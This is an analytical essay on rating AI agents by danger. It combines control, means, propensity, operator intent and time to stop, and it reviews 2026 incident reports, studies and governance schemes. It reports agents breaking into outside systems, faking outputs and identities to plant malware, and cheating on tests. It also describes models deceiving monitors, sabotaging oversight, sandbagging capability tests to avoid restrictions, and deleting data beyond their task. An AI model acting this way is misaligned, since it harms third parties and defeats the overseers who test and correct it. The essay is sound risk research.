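One break-in refutes the claim that agents are safe if a competent company owns them, or if they have no permission to use the internet. It cannot show how often such agents do harm, because the rate would be 1% if OpenAI had run 100 similar tests but 0.01% if it had run 10,000. The incident also included no equally capable agent without an owner for comparison.

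The account of this incident has gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates and questions they could investigate, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of it. About 7% of the agents' records contained outputs that the agents had faked. The fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out more convincing ones. OpenAI itself is the main source for what happened before 7 July and after 13 July.

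Other organisations soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, so it found roughly one break-in per 47,000 records. In August, Anthropic identified a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed.

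Britain's AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. Cyber Daily reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs (8%). Constantin's *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to persuade a human to approve it. In a paper that Willison quotes, the institute said that none of the attempts succeeded and that it knew of no real-world harm. Also on 4 August, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents, including one in which a model broke into a real website.

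The rate in AISI's tests was almost 4,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first search, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI counted any run with an unsanctioned action. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

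These cases can't show whether control or capability better predicts harm, because they are too alike in both. Each involved a capable model, a known owner and a test with reduced safeguards. They differ more in how long the owner took to notice. Anthropic found its January incident in August. AISI's agents began acting on 25 July. Its staff noticed on 28 July and opened an investigation within an hour.

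## Tests of whether capability predicts harmful behaviour

The incidents of summer 2026 all involved highly capable models. In a laboratory, researchers can compare such models with weaker ones by giving them all the same tasks, tools and supervision and counting how often each misbehaves. Most of these tests measure a model's propensity to act harmfully.

### Scoring 13 models

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues tested whether short, cheap measurements of a model could predict how often it would fail in longer simulations. They scored 13 models between 0 and 1 on 13 traits, using 29 sets of tasks, and grouped the traits into three factors:

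- Misaligned motive (M): curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety.
- Harm-enabling capability (C): working without human help, hacking, and skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.
- Monitoring evasion (E): noticing a monitor, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, and sabotaging the monitor.

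To test self-preservation, researchers found dilemmas to which a model always gave the same answer. They then changed the dilemmas so that giving that answer would threaten the model's survival, and counted how often the model switched. In one hacking test, they ran the model's attack code against a target program.

They averaged the traits within each factor and multiplied the three averages to get a loss-of-control (LoC) score:

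LoC = M × C × E

Hypothetical factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, multiply to give an overall score of 0.096. The models' actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These scores are not probabilities, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of the simulated cases.

### How well the score predicted failures

The simulations consisted of 20 scenarios with 20 versions of each, or 400 cases. In one scenario, an agent has to train a model on a computer where another program is using memory the agent needs. The agent might kill the other program and then try to convince a monitor that this was routine. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 acted as the monitor. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the dangerous action and the monitor missed it.

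A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounted for about 71% of the variation in that rate. When Huang and colleagues compared models scenario by scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, and the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The scenario-by-scenario correlation was between 0.51 and 0.64 in each of the four groups of scenarios.

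Part of that fall is probably noise, because each model faced only 20 cases per scenario. If a model's true failure rate is 30%, chance alone will typically shift the measured rate by about 10 percentage points. The figure of 0.84 is also uncertain. With 13 models, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.95, and that may be too narrow, because five of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen family and may fail in similar ways.

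GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro more often. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to monitoring evasion. On average, models scored 0.71 for noticing a monitor and 0.21 for tending to sabotage it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at noticing monitors but seldom acted on what it noticed.

One result supports using capability as a warning sign. Three of the Qwen models can run with or without step-by-step reasoning. Turning reasoning on generally improved their capabilities and raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%.

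### Problems with the study

Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, all traits they had already scored. Some of the scoring tasks also nearly repeat the simulation. The sabotage tasks, for example, measure how often a model can complete a risky job without the monitor catching it, which is almost the definition of a failure. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that short tests of these traits predict the results of longer tests of the same traits, but weaker evidence about other kinds of harm, such as a hospital agent's unit error.

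Some scenarios also included instructions to misbehave. In one published example, the agent's instructions were to copy malicious code to a hidden folder before deleting the original. A model that did this was doing as it was told, so its failure is evidence of obedience to a bad operator at least as much as of a motive of its own.

The definition of failure is also narrow. An agent that took the dangerous action openly and was caught by the monitor counted the same as an agent that behaved well. The PocketOS deletion would not have counted as a failure if a monitor had noticed it in the log afterwards, however much data the company had lost.

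The study scored each case as either a failure or not, so killing another program to free memory counted as much as making a chemical weapon in a simulated laboratory. It therefore measures how often failures happen but not how much harm they would do. The models also worked in the same prepared environments, with the same money, computing power and access, so the study tests the effect of capability but not of those resources.

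A smaller experiment in the same study avoids some of these problems by comparing one model before and after extra training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B against its three worst motives. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on five tests of general ability barely changed, from 86.2 to 85.7. When they instead told the monitor which tricks the original model was prone to, the rate fell only to 30%. Both measures together reduced it to 22%. In this case, changing the model's propensity reduced failures more than improving the supervision did.

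### Capability on its own

Huang and colleagues write that the risk "cannot be explained by capability alone". But they do not report how strongly capability alone correlates with failures, and readers cannot calculate it because the factor scores are published only as charts, without the numbers. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the other two factors improve the prediction.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) does publish the numbers, but it measures cheating rather than loss of control. It tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles, in which the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. An agent counted as cheating if it searched the web for a published solution or looked for the answer in the test's own files. With no instruction against cheating, the models tried to cheat on 33% of the tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues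 saw no systematic relationship between skill and cheating.

Their counts allow a rough comparison of skill with cheating. A fair measure of skill excludes answers obtained by cheating, so the best one is probably the number of puzzles each model solved honestly under the strictest instructions, when cheating was rare. The models solved an average of 7.9 puzzles this way. When nobody had told them not to cheat, they tried to cheat on an average of 7.6 puzzles.

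To get the correlation, take each model's distance from both averages, multiply the two distances, and add up the results for all 22 models. This comes to 84.2. The squared distances add up to 301.3 for cheating and 603.8 for skill. Then:

r = 84.2 / √(301.3 × 603.8) = 0.20

Skill accounted for about 4% of the variation in cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both strong, with 14 and 16 honest solutions, but Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 15 puzzles and GPT-5.5 on 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 2 honestly and tried to cheat on 12. With 22 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.24 to 0.57, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a moderate one is possible.

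Instructions had a much larger effect. When Kouremetis and colleagues listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, attempts to cheat fell from 33% of tasks to 8.5%. Opus 4.8's attempts fell from 15 to none. The models were no less skilled, and on average they solved more puzzles honestly. Web searches for answers fell sharply, but attempts to read the test's files rose slightly, from 15 tasks to 20.

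*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AISI, also found no clear trend in cheating as capability rose. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI thinks the details of a model's training strongly affect the rate.

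### Two sets of cheating rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both fooling the scorer and crossing a boundary to get a job done. One agent, asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

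In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat. For example, an agent might have to work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, when the coordinates are in a file it can find. Noticing the file is allowed, but trying to read it counts as cheating. Three of the models they tested also appear in Gray Swan's results, including two whose rates come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

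| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Both tests put Opus 5.5 far below the other two. But GPT-6 Astra cheated 47% of the time in CheatBench, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, almost never cheated in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have trained out much of the cheating, or Gray Swan's scenarios may be less likely to elicit it. No version of Astra was run on both tests, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

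Even a single model's cheating rate varies with the task and the software used to run it. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of CheatBench's ten categories, but opened a planted mathematical proof 62% of the time. Phan and colleagues also replaced the developer's own software for connecting a model to its tools with a general version, and the average cheating rate for one model, Muse Spark 1.3, rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

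Test results conflict on whether more capable models behave more harmfully. In Gray Swan's results, the stronger models, if anything, cheated less. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. They include Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest closed model in Raschka's comparison, which had a cheating rate of 4.1%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most.

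In CheatBench, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than three current models on matched tasks. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the older models finding fewer of the planted clues and acting on fewer of those they found. Acting on fewer clues is a difference in propensity, but finding fewer is closer to a difference in skill, because an agent that searches its surroundings more thoroughly has more chances to cheat. The pattern had exceptions, such as creative writing, where GPT-5 cheated 95% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 35%.

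### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's propensity to misbehave can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents had to write a program that would pass a set of tests. One test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it, and the instructions forbade tricks to get round it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

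Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison doesn't prove by itself that the neighbours were the cause, because Vaid planted only the first cheater and didn't choose which other agents would cheat.

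Other experiments in the series did control what each agent saw. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the shared record contained no cheats, and 86% of the time when it contained one cheat marked as accepted. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate from 17% to 58%. Each model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so neither increase reflects a change in underlying skill, and a capability test would have given both groups the same score.

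The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When Vaid gave the networks a different programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. All the tasks were programming problems, so the size of the effect in other work is unknown.

Vaid also tested ways of stopping the spread. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still broke the rule. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. An operator who catches and rejects every cheat may still have too little control if other agents can read the rejected work.

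### Propensity as a third predictor

An agent's propensity for harmful behaviour is separate from both control and means. An inspector who knows only that an agent has a large budget and a working off switch can't tell whether it cheats in one run in a hundred or in most of them. In the formula p × d × t, propensity is part of p, the chance that an agent starts a harmful course of action.

Control affects propensity mainly by directing the model. The strict instructions in the hacking puzzles changed what the models did without changing who could stop them. OpenAI saw a similar effect after the Hugging Face incident, when using the instructions and software from its products sharply reduced attacks outside the task. A propensity score is therefore most useful when the test uses the same instructions, tools and neighbouring agents as real use.

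Even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. How much that matters depends on whether each cheat would do little damage or could be catastrophic.

A cheating rate is also weak evidence of what an agent will do for a criminal. The tests mostly measure whether agents break rules set by people with legitimate tasks, but the criminal's hacking agent does harm by following its operator's wishes. Gray Swan measures resistance to misuse separately. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold difference. Their cheating rates, 0.8% and 8.0%, differ tenfold.

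### Why a rate does not give the size of the harm

AISI's measure gives a cheating run the same weight whether the agent searched the internet for a solution or attacked a computer outside the test. In one of AISI's evaluations, a task was misconfigured and impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against weaker defences.

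Differences in the resources agents control can easily outweigh differences in how often they misbehave. Suppose that whenever an agent cheats, its operator loses the agent's entire budget. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs and can spend $5 million has an expected loss of $40,000 per run. One that cheats in 62.8% of runs and can spend $50 has an expected loss of about $31. If both had the same budget, the second agent's expected loss would be nearly 80 times the first's.

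Reports from ordinary use suggest that the damage from misbehaviour is very uneven. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* describes 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, collected by the project Reward Hacking in the Wild. About 41% describe no real damage, and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. If each of these severe incidents cost $100,000 and each of the others $100, the severe ones would account for 97% of the losses. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may be more likely to post about serious cases. Only 6% of the complaints involve reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Vaid studied, so a low cheating rate would be weak evidence about most of the other problems.

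Capability may therefore affect the severity of harm more than its frequency. AISI warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models improve, even if it doesn't become more frequent, because a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.

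## A classification that combines control and means

A regulator or insurer who wants to sort AI agents by danger needs four facts about each one:

- **Means:** how much damage the agent could do in an hour with its skill, money, computing power and access.
- **Propensity:** how often it acts harmfully under real working conditions.
- **The controller's intent:** whether the person who directs the agent wants the harm.
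- **Time to stop:** how long it would take someone who wants the harm to end to notice it and stop the agent.

In the expected-harm formula, propensity and intent determine the chance of harm, while means and time to stop determine its size.

"Time to stop" measures effective control in hours. It doesn't count the criminal's own off switch, because the criminal doesn't want to use it. It does include the time needed to notice the harm. OpenAI's alarm, for example, came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began.

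An inspector can measure time to stop by having an agent do something forbidden but harmless and timing how long the staff take to halt it. Some companies have begun to measure their own oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, includes a measure of how well the company can oversee agents on its systems and intervene in what they do.

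### What existing schemes record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a loss of control. An AI system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The environment includes the AI's access and permissions, and the importance of the systems it interacts with. For example, an agent with access to cloud infrastructure could create machines to run copies of itself, but a customer-service chatbot could not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for assessments of both capability and propensity.

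This scheme treats loss of control as the outcome to predict, so control is not one of its inputs. It therefore doesn't cover the criminal's hacking agent, which never escapes control. Its entries also go out of date quickly. In February, the report gave the doubling time of agents' time horizons as seven months, about twice METR's November figure.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) advise governments to look at where and for what purpose people deploy a system, what resources and channels it can use, and what it has permission to do. A military system that only transcribes archive documents carries less risk than one that helps to select targets, even if both run on the same model. They leave capability and propensity out of their practical advice, arguing that researchers don't yet agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, what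 skills make up each one, or at what level it becomes dangerous.

Governments can apply this advice today, but a skilled agent can get around the limits it recommends, as some of OpenAI's test agents did when they reached the internet. Stix and colleagues accept that more advanced systems may do the same or persuade people to lift the limits.

Stix and colleagues also created the loss-of-control scale that Bollinger and colleagues borrowed. Its axes are severity and persistence, and persistence is close to time to stop. But they plotted 12 scenarios from the literature using each scenario's estimated economic cost for both axes. Every scenario therefore has the same score for severity and persistence, so the plot can't show whether the worst events are also the hardest to stop.

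*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents rather than events, giving each a level from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for the first three but only 2 for generality, because it only drives. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only the game.

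Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy to decide how much oversight an agent needs and efficacy to judge how much risk it poses. This uses both control and means sensibly, but the profile has no entry for propensity or intent, so a bank's payment agent and a thief's copy of it could have identical profiles. The efficacy levels are also coarse. Read literally, they would put a robot vacuum cleaner at level 3 because it has a small effect on a physical room, the same level Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets when it can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the levels heuristics and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility.

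In January 2026, Singapore's government launched guidance for companies that deploy agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), separates factors that make harm worse from factors that make it more likely. Write access, sensitive data and irreversible actions increase the impact. Autonomy, complex tasks and reliance on an outside supplier increase the likelihood. Access to external systems is on both lists because an agent on the open web can disrupt other people's systems and is more exposed to attackers' hidden instructions.

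IMDA describes how one software company, Dayos, used similar factors to classify its internal IT requests. Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Two weeks between audits would be dangerous for an agent that could delete a database, but every mistake on these requests is reversible. Another 30% of requests need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

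Dayos used its classification to decide how much control to apply, rather than treating control as a fixed property of the agent. IMDA's lists omit the operator's intent, presumably because the guidance is for companies that want their agents to behave well. They also omit the model's skill and propensity, though IMDA advises companies to test agents before deployment.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) do include intent in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which helps governments prepare for AI crises. They sort scenarios, not agents, along six axes with two values each. The axes include intent (whether somebody is aiming at the outcome), whether that person has the authority to use the AI for it, and whether a human approves the decisive action. They use three of the axes for each type of crisis, and the three for loss of control don't include intent.

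| Scheme | Means | Propensity | Controller's intent | Effective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Capability, access and permissions | Yes | Only an intent to undermine control | No, because losing it is the outcome |
| Stix and colleagues | Access and permissions | No | No | Persistence, for events only |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Efficacy, goal complexity and generality | No | No | Autonomy |
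| IMDA | Access and permissions | No | No | Autonomy, reversibility and reliance on suppliers |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Who has access, and whether AI has improved itself | No | Yes | Whether a human approves the decisive action |

None of the five records all four facts, and none measures effective control in hours.

### Thresholds based on one number

Some laws use a much simpler test based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer can count these operations before anyone uses the model, and for years more training compute usually meant a more capable model.

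That relationship is weakening. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 after three and a half years.

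Capable models already fall below the higher threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

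backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that the figures also undermine proposed international agreements, which would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may still have taken more than 10^26 operations.

A lower compute threshold would cover more models, but regulators would still learn little about an agent from it. A criminal and a bank can run the same open-weight model, and the threshold would put both agents in the same class. A compute threshold is more useful for deciding which developers a regulator should question first.

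Kaplan sees similar problems with another single number, pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The proposal ties capability to control, but loss is a poor guide to capability because it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning.

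In Kaplan's examples, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, at 137 to 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Such a limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

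### Five agents, three rankings

An example with invented numbers shows how the rankings differ. The five agents are:

- A criminal's hacking agent, which attacks one hospital network a year. The criminal watches it closely, and the hospital's staff need three days to shut it out.
- The closed shop's chatbot, which still gives out the old opening hours.
- A bank's payment agent, which can send $5 million an hour. Staff and automatic limits would halt it within six minutes.
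- A laboratory's test agents, which are expert hackers running with reduced safeguards. Nobody reads their reasoning, and an alarm would take eight days.
- A small program that copies itself from one computer to another. Each copy costs the computer's owner $1 an hour, and the copies multiply as in the earlier growth model, from one to 33 in a year.

| Agent | Chance of harm in a year | Damage per hour | Time to stop | Expected damage in the first year |
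|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal's hacking agent | 100% | $200,000 | 3 days | $14.4 million |
| Laboratory's test agents | 5% | $1 million | 8 days | $9.6 million |
| Self-copying program | 100% | $1 per copy | More than a year | $81,000 |
| Bank's payment agent | 2% | $5 million | 6 minutes | $10,000 |
| Abandoned chatbot | 100% | 1 cent | More than a year | $88 |

The next table ranks the agents from 1, the most dangerous, to 5. The ranking by control alone is based on how far anyone owns, directs, watches and can stop each agent. In that ranking, the chatbot comes just below the self-copying program because its hosting company could turn it off. The ranking by means alone is based on the damage each agent could do per hour today. The combined ranking is based on expected damage, so it also includes propensity and intent.

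| Agent | Control alone | Means alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal's hacking agent | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Laboratory's test agents | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-copying program | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Bank's payment agent | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Abandoned chatbot | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The criminal's agent is the most dangerous of the five because of the criminal's intent, but it doesn't come first in either single ranking. It looks safest by control because the criminal supervises it well, and it has less access to money than the bank's agent.

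The bank's agent has the greatest means but low expected damage, because it rarely misbehaves and the bank would stop it within minutes. The low expected damage depends heavily on control. If the bank took eight days to stop the agent, it would rise from $10,000 to $19.2 million, the highest of the five.

The laboratory's agents rank high both by means and in the combined ranking. They rank in the middle by control alone, because the laboratory owns them and could stop them if it noticed a problem. A monitor that cut the time needed to stop them to one hour would reduce the expected damage from $9.6 million to $50,000.

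The self-copying program has very limited means today, so a ranking by means underestimates the harm it could do. If nobody removes any copies, it will do about $89 million of damage in its third year. The ranking by control gives a better warning here, but it also puts the chatbot second, which will never do much harm because it has almost no means and does not grow.

### Weights and yes-or-no tests

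A combined score can hide a judgement about how much control and means each matter, and that judgement can decide which agent ranks as most dangerous. Suppose an official ranks the agents by control, giving 5 points to the most dangerous, 4 to the next, and so on, then does the same for means and adds the two scores. The bank's agent, the laboratory's agents and the self-copying program tie on 7 points. The bank's agent comes first if means count double, and the self-copying program comes first if control does.

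The criminal's agent comes last with equal weights, and no other weights could put it first, because the bank's agent scores higher on both control and means. Only a score that includes intent can correct this ranking.

Adding points also assumes that every step on a scale is the same size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so nobody can say whether one model's lead over another is twice as large as a different lead. Dollars and hours do have equal steps, and multiplying them gives a result that people can check against real losses. But estimating how many dollars of damage an agent's skill could do still takes judgement.

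Only part of the ranking depends on such judgements. If the chance of harm from the laboratory's agents were 10% instead of 5%, they would rank above the criminal's agent, so the order of the top two is uncertain. But the criminal's agent has an expected cost 1,440 times that of the bank's agent, and modest errors in the estimates would not change their order. An official could publish a range for each agent rather than a single score.

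Another option is to use conditions instead of an aggregate score. Mengesha and colleagues select government measures by checking whether each one meets requirements such as being effective and having no realistic substitute. They prefer this partly because governments with different priorities can then use the same ratings. They admit that leaving out weights is not neutral either, since whoever chooses the scenarios influences the result.

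The same approach could work for agents, with two questions:

1. Could the agent do more than $1 million of damage before someone who wants to end the harm could stop it?
2. Is there a specific reason to expect harm, such as a criminal operator, reduced safeguards or a record of misbehaviour?

The criminal's agent and the laboratory's agents meet both conditions. The bank's agent does not meet the first, because it could do only $500,000 of damage in six minutes. The self-copying program would meet the first condition after about 20 months, so an inspector would need to set a date to check it again. The $1 million limit is still a judgement, but everyone can see it and argue about it. The drawback of this method is that it treats an agent just above the limit very differently from one just below it.

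### Gaming and missing facts

A company that wants a lower danger rating will change whichever input is easiest to change. It could name an owner for each agent and install alerts that nobody reads. It could also split one agent with a $5 million budget into 100 agents with $50,000 each. Even a rating based on a single number can be manipulated. Kaplan notes that a developer could, with almost no effort, make a model's pretraining loss look worse without making the model weaker.

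A combined classification has more inputs to manipulate, and falsifying one may be enough to lower an agent's classification. If a company reports that it can stop an agent in one hour when it actually takes ten, the expected damage will be understated by 90%. Unannounced drills and counting all of an operator's agents together would make manipulation harder.

The models can also distort the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. An inspector who relied on those scores would underestimate the models' means, even if the developer had been honest.

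Outsiders often lack the facts that a combined classification needs. Hugging Face couldn't tell who owned its attacker, let alone how quickly the owner could stop it. Even invited experts can't always publish what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk assessors have.

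This objection also applies to compute thresholds. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes, so outsiders have to estimate it.

A regulator could assume the worst plausible value for any missing fact until the operator supplies evidence. An honest company would then have a reason to disclose how quickly it can stop its agents. A criminal would not respond, but the resulting high rating would probably be accurate.

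### Using control status to choose a response

Someone might agree that control alone is a poor way to rank agents by danger and still want to record it first, because it is the best guide to responding when an agent causes harm. From that record, people can learn whom to call and whether anyone can switch the agent off.

| Agent | Whom to contact | Whether they can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's payment agent | The bank's operations staff | Yes, within minutes |
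| Laboratory's test agents | The laboratory's security team | Yes, once it knows about the problem |
| Abandoned chatbot | The hosting company | Yes |
| Criminal's hacking agent | The police and the company that hosts the agent or its model | Only if they can find the right account or machine |
| Self-copying program | The owners of the infected computers | Each owner can remove only their own copies |

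Responders need this information before an incident. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government would have to know who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom to consult, and what legal power it had to make the cloud company shut the model down. In their pilot study, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated. None of the 12 had a realistic substitute, so a gap in any one could make the whole response fail. These ratings are preliminary because at most two people rated each capability.

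The argument is a good reason to record control status, but responders also need other facts. They need to know the controller's intent, because calling the criminal would only warn them that the police were coming. They also need to know the agent's means to decide what to do first. An emergency team with reports about both the hospital and the chatbot should start with the hospital. If the agent is skilled enough to move to another machine, the team may need to contact several hosting companies at once.

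Choosing a response also overlaps somewhat with predicting harm, because a victim who can reach the right person quickly shortens the time to stop and so reduces the expected damage. A public register could list, for each agent, a contact who can switch it off and how long that person took in the latest drill. To use the register during an attack, the victim would need a way to match the attacking agent to its entry, such as the markers that Chocron and colleagues propose.
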